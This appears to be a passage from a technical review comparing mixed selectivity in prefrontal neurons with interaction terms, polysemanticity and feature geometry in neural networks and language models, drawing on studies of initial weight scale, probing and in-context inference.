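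Neither function produced a reusable direction for the answer in the single hidden layer when the clusters were arranged as an exclusive-or problem. Deeper networks have more layers in which to build one. When Alleman and colleagues trained deeper networks on similarly inseparable groupings, the later layers came closer to the geometry of the answers. A network may therefore represent an answer in a scrambled code in one layer and as a simple direction in the next.

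Many language models use activation functions that are bounded below but not above. On this evidence, these models should keep more of the input's structure than any one task requires.

### Large and small initial weights

Training usually starts from random connection strengths, called weights, and their initial size affects the code the network learns. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022), Flesch, Juechems and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units to judge the position of a blurred spot. The answer depended on the spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other.

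With large initial weights, the connections into the hidden layer changed relatively little, and the network solved the task mainly by learning to read out a random mixture. Theorists call this lazy learning. With small initial weights, the hidden layer reorganized and suppressed whichever position was irrelevant in the current context, which is called rich learning.

| | Large initial weights (scale 3.0) | Small initial weights (scale 0.01) |
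|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 95% of the variance | 9 | 6 |
| Components needed for full accuracy | 8 | 3 |
| Speed of learning | Up to ten times faster | Slower |
| Tolerance of noise in the input | Lower | Higher |

The low-dimensional code still contains interaction terms, since up to about 60% of its units responded in only one context. If a unit's response varies with horizontal position in one context and the unit is silent in the other, its interaction term is as strong as its position effect. The formula for the bent square implies that a position readout trained on such units in one context would perform at chance in the other.

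A linear readout can't do this task unless the network's activity includes interactions between position and context. Starting with small weights removes the interactions that the task doesn't need. Two horizontal positions, two vertical positions and two contexts make eight conditions, whose activity patterns could spread along seven axes. The task needs only three axes, one for horizontal position when it matters, one for vertical position when it matters, and one for context. Each has a plain meaning, so a code can rely on nonlinear mixing and still consist of a few interpretable directions.

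Flesch and colleagues also scanned the brains of people who judged pictures of trees by how dense their branches were in one context and how dense their leaves were in the other. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and a region in the middle of the cingulate cortex matched the geometry of the networks with small initial weights. People whose activity matched it more closely also let the irrelevant property influence their choices less.

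The resemblance has limits. Patterns in these three regions took 15 to 19 components to explain 95% of the variance, compared with nine in early visual cortex, so they were not low-dimensional in the usual sense, although the match to the predicted geometry needed only two components. Scans also average activity across cells, which can hide interactions that differ from cell to cell. The single-neuron evidence comes from earlier recordings of two monkeys, only one of which showed the predicted geometry. Activity in the other mostly followed a single property of the stimulus. Flesch and colleagues later corrected the published monkey results, in which they had switched the labels for colour and motion.

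They suggest that their results differ from the 2013 recordings because remembering a few unrelated pictures offers little to generalize, whereas the trees in their task were all new but varied in the same two ways. They do not treat the initial weights as a model of real synapses. A penalty on large weights, which is also common in training language models, produced the low-dimensional code even when the initial weights were large.

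### How interactions survive training

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out the course of training exactly for a simplified network without a nonlinear activation function. The data have two variables, shape and colour. Let ν be the variance of their interaction divided by the variance of the shape effect. The parallelism score for shape is then

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν),

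which is the earlier formula for two objects and two tasks with ν = c²/a². If ν is νx in the inputs and νy in the outputs that the network must produce, then after long training its value in a single hidden layer is √(νx νy).

For example, if the inputs are fully scrambled (νx = 1) and the required outputs have νy = 0.25, the hidden layer ends with ν = 0.5 and a parallelism score of 0.33. With nine hidden layers, the last one reaches a score of 0.55, close to the outputs' score of 0.6. Networks with small initial weights come close to a score of 1 during training and can stay there for a very long time before falling.

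In an ordinary classification task, the network has to report shape and colour separately, so νy is zero and the directions eventually become parallel. Yang and colleagues note that νy may not be negligible when a network learns to predict the next word. They also prove that, in very wide networks, applying a ReLU-like or tanh-like function never makes the directions more parallel and generally makes them less so. Each nonlinear step therefore tends to add interactions, whether or not the task requires them.

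Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, similarly found that when a ReLU network could solve a task either with a flat boundary or by treating it as exclusive-or, it ended up with whichever solution it could learn faster, which was sometimes exclusive-or.

In a larger task, the networks had to list an object's properties. Some properties were the same in every context, while others belonged to one of three contexts. Training produced context modules that were each active in two contexts but contributed to the properties of all three, whereas an engineer might build one module for the shared properties and one for each context. The learned arrangement caused errors, which other modules learned to cancel. Jarvis and colleagues attribute it to the fact that reusing the same units lets the network reduce its errors fastest. The tendency became stronger with more contexts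 and more layers.

This result is more direct evidence against the monosemanticity assumption than the prefrontal recordings are. One can describe when a module is active, but its output can be understood only together with the outputs that correct it. The networks were small and the task was artificial, so it is unknown how far the result extends to feature directions in language models.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

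*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) equates polysemanticity with mixed selectivity. The comparison is loose because units can become polysemantic for several reasons, not all of which involve nonlinear mixing.

Superposition, which comes from a shortage of dimensions, mixes features linearly. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed, however, that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. Random initial weights sometimes connect two features to the same unit, and training can then strengthen the overlap, for instance through noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity. Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers simplified models, although Lecomte and colleagues also saw the effect in trained ones. The prefrontal mixing in the 2010 model of Rigotti and colleagues also starts with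 random connections, but that model needs the combinations to choose a response, whereas the overlap that Lecomte and colleagues describe serves no purpose.

Units can also mix two variables in order to multiply them. If x and y are each +1 or −1, then

|x + y| − |x − y| = 2xy.

A pair of ReLU units can compute each absolute value. One of the four units outputs max(x + y, 0), which is 2 if both variables are +1 and 0 otherwise. This is the conjunction neuron from the table of invented firing rates, and the product that the four units compute together is what a linear readout needs for exclusive-or. For variables with a continuous range, similar units can approximate the squares in

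xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

Of these causes, multiplication most closely resembles nonlinear mixed selectivity, and it doesn't require superposition. One could reply that the sum and the difference are the real features, so each unit is selective for only one of them. Whether a unit counts as mixed depends, as it does for neurons, on which variables one starts from.

Some apparent mixing may come from language. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that different concepts that activate a unit may share a word form. For example, a unit that responds to river banks and savings banks might be responding only to the word "bank".

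A list of the inputs that most activate a unit does not show whether the unit mixes variables linearly or nonlinearly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* quotes a description of a unit that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Testing whether its response includes an interaction term would require showing the network faces alone, cars alone, both together and neither. Physiologists design their experiments to include all the combinations, but a search for the inputs that most activate a unit leaves most of them out. The many reports of polysemantic units therefore do not measure nonlinear mixing.

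### Interaction terms in language models

Researchers can look for interactions in a language model by training a probe for exclusive-or. In 2024 an interpretability researcher did this with LLaMA-2-13B, expecting to find nothing. The inputs were true and false statements about the locations of cities, with and without a negation, and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether either the speaker was Alice or the statement contained a negation, but not both, even though the model has no obvious use for that combination. Probes for other unrelated pairs worked as well. But another researcher, who tried a similar test on a different model, got no more than 75% accuracy, which a probe can reach without any interaction, although probes for the separate features exceeded 90%. Some participants in the discussion suggested that the model computes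 many combinations in advance because later layers might need a few of them. Others thought the combinations were by-products, which arise because the model encodes one feature slightly differently when another is present. A test with shuffled weights gave evidence that the combinations weren't due to pure chance, though random networks can also produce them if they encode each feature many times. The exclusive-or directions had much less variance than those for the speaker and the negation, and a probe for truth that was trained only on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

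These results fit a slightly bent square, in which the interaction is strong enough to decode but too weak to prevent generalization. They don't show how strong interactions are when a model has to make an inference, as the monkeys did in the hidden-context task. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapted that kind of task to text. On each trial, a model received one of four nonsense words, answered "left" or "right", and was told whether it had won $25, $5 or nothing. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. As with the monkeys, a correct response to an item that had not yet appeared since the reversal was taken as evidence of inference.

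They compared sessions in which the models made this inference with sessions in which they did not, using open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Directions for the words were almost perfectly parallel across the two rules in both kinds of session. The direction for the current rule was less regular:

| Measure for the current rule | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
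| Ordinary decoding | 79% | 86% |
| Cross-condition generalization | 75% | 85% |
| Parallelism score | 0.41 | 0.50 |

By the formula for two variables, a score of 0.50 means that the interaction between word and rule has about a third of the variance of the rule's own effect, and a score of 0.41 means it has about 42%. Imprecise averages also lower the score, so the true shares may be smaller. Either way, these models had clear interaction terms as well as a reusable direction, and the interaction was weaker when they made the inference.

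Larger models made the inference more often, and their activity also gave better decoding of the rule, so the table may partly reflect model size. Two interventions provide better evidence. Training on other sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76% and the parallelism score for the rule from 0.48 to 0.64. In the other intervention, Zeng and Wang only pushed the directions for the rule, the response and the outcome to be parallel across conditions, without training the models to predict the task's sequences. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43%. Applying this pressure to the higher layers affected accuracy about four times as much as applying it to the lower ones. The method requires sorting the activity by the true rule, so the training may have taught the models something about the rules as well as changing the geometry.

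Yang and colleagues tested their prediction about activation functions on a small language model, Gemma 4 E2B. For each of 18 language pairs, they took 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre", and measured how parallel the vectors from each word to its translation were. Replacing the activation function just before the measured layer with a linear one made the vectors more parallel for all 18 language pairs, but probes transferred to new words only about one percentage point better on average. The nonlinear step therefore added interactions, as predicted, but in this case they hardly affected generalization.

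Some features take up more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. The circle on which some language models represent the days of the week seems to be at least approximately irreducible.

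Engels and colleagues intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use them to calculate with days and months. Such a calculation requires an interaction. If the starting day is at angle α and the number of days to add corresponds to angle β, then the answer's horizontal position on the circle is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Both terms are products, so neither the starting day nor the number of days affects the answer on its own when all combinations are equally common. If a week had two days, this would be exclusive-or. The answer still has a simple meaning and its own place in a plane. The circles are therefore a problem for the idea that each direction has a meaning in isolation, but not for the broader idea that a network's activity divides into small, intelligible parts.

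### Whether a language model needs the same kind of mixing

Nastase, Zada and colleagues make the strongest recent claim that brains and language models are alike in this respect, in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (*Neuron*, 2026). They argue that both have probably converged on the same way of handling language, a high-dimensional population code whose units each respond to many kinds of linguistic structure. They argue against the theory that the mind handles language by applying rules to symbols. They also say that phonetic, grammatical and semantic relations correspond to different directions in the population's activity, so their comparison combines mixed units with feature directions.

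Their examples suggest that language contains both kinds of task that Johnston and Fusi used. The regular past tense works much the same way for thousands of verbs, so a few shared directions could serve them all. But English speakers say "he drove her crazy" and not "he drove her sad", and that choice depends on the particular combination of verb and adjective, like the label of a single chamber. Language models should then have reusable directions with some nonlinear distortion. How much distortion depends on whether they face the demands that favour mixing in the prefrontal cortex.

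**Number and sparsity of variables.** In a typical laboratory task, each value of a variable occurs on a large share of trials. If two independent binary features are each present half the time, a readout that computes "or" instead of exclusive-or is wrong on 25% of trials. If each is present only 1% of the time, the readout is wrong in one case in 10,000. Computing an interaction between two rare features therefore helps a network very little unless the pair has a special meaning, as "New" and "York" do. A network also couldn't store every interaction, since a million features form about 500 billion pairs. This argument is much weaker for properties that always have a value, such as the language of a text or whether a statement is negated. If nonlinear mixing like that in the prefrontal cortex is common in language models, it probably involves properties of this kind.

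Unlike a neuron's firing, a language model's internal activity is essentially the same each time it processes the same text. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman's argument that mixing protects against noise therefore gives little reason to expect mixing in a language model. Without noise, the next layer can also use weak interactions more easily, because it doesn't have to average over many units to detect them. So if an interaction explains only a small share of the variance, that is weaker evidence that it is unimportant in a language model than in a brain.

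A single unit in a language model has the same limit as a linear readout of the prefrontal cortex. But a language model has many layers, each with its own nonlinear step, so it can compute an interaction shortly before using it. Its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, also multiply activity from different positions in the text. The necessary interactions don't all have to be present until the end, where weighted sums of the activity give a score for each possible next word. The brain also has many stages of processing, so this difference is one of degree.

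A code that already contains all the interactions is most valuable to an animal that must quickly learn an unpredictable new rule by changing only a readout. This is why the networks with large initial weights learned up to ten times faster. A language model in ordinary use doesn't change its weights. It adapts to a new rule through the text it has already processed, so its activity must identify the rule in a way that also works for inputs it hasn't yet seen under that rule. In Zeng and Wang's experiments, both adapting within a session and learning the task through further training were accompanied by a more parallel direction for the rule, and hence relatively weaker interactions.
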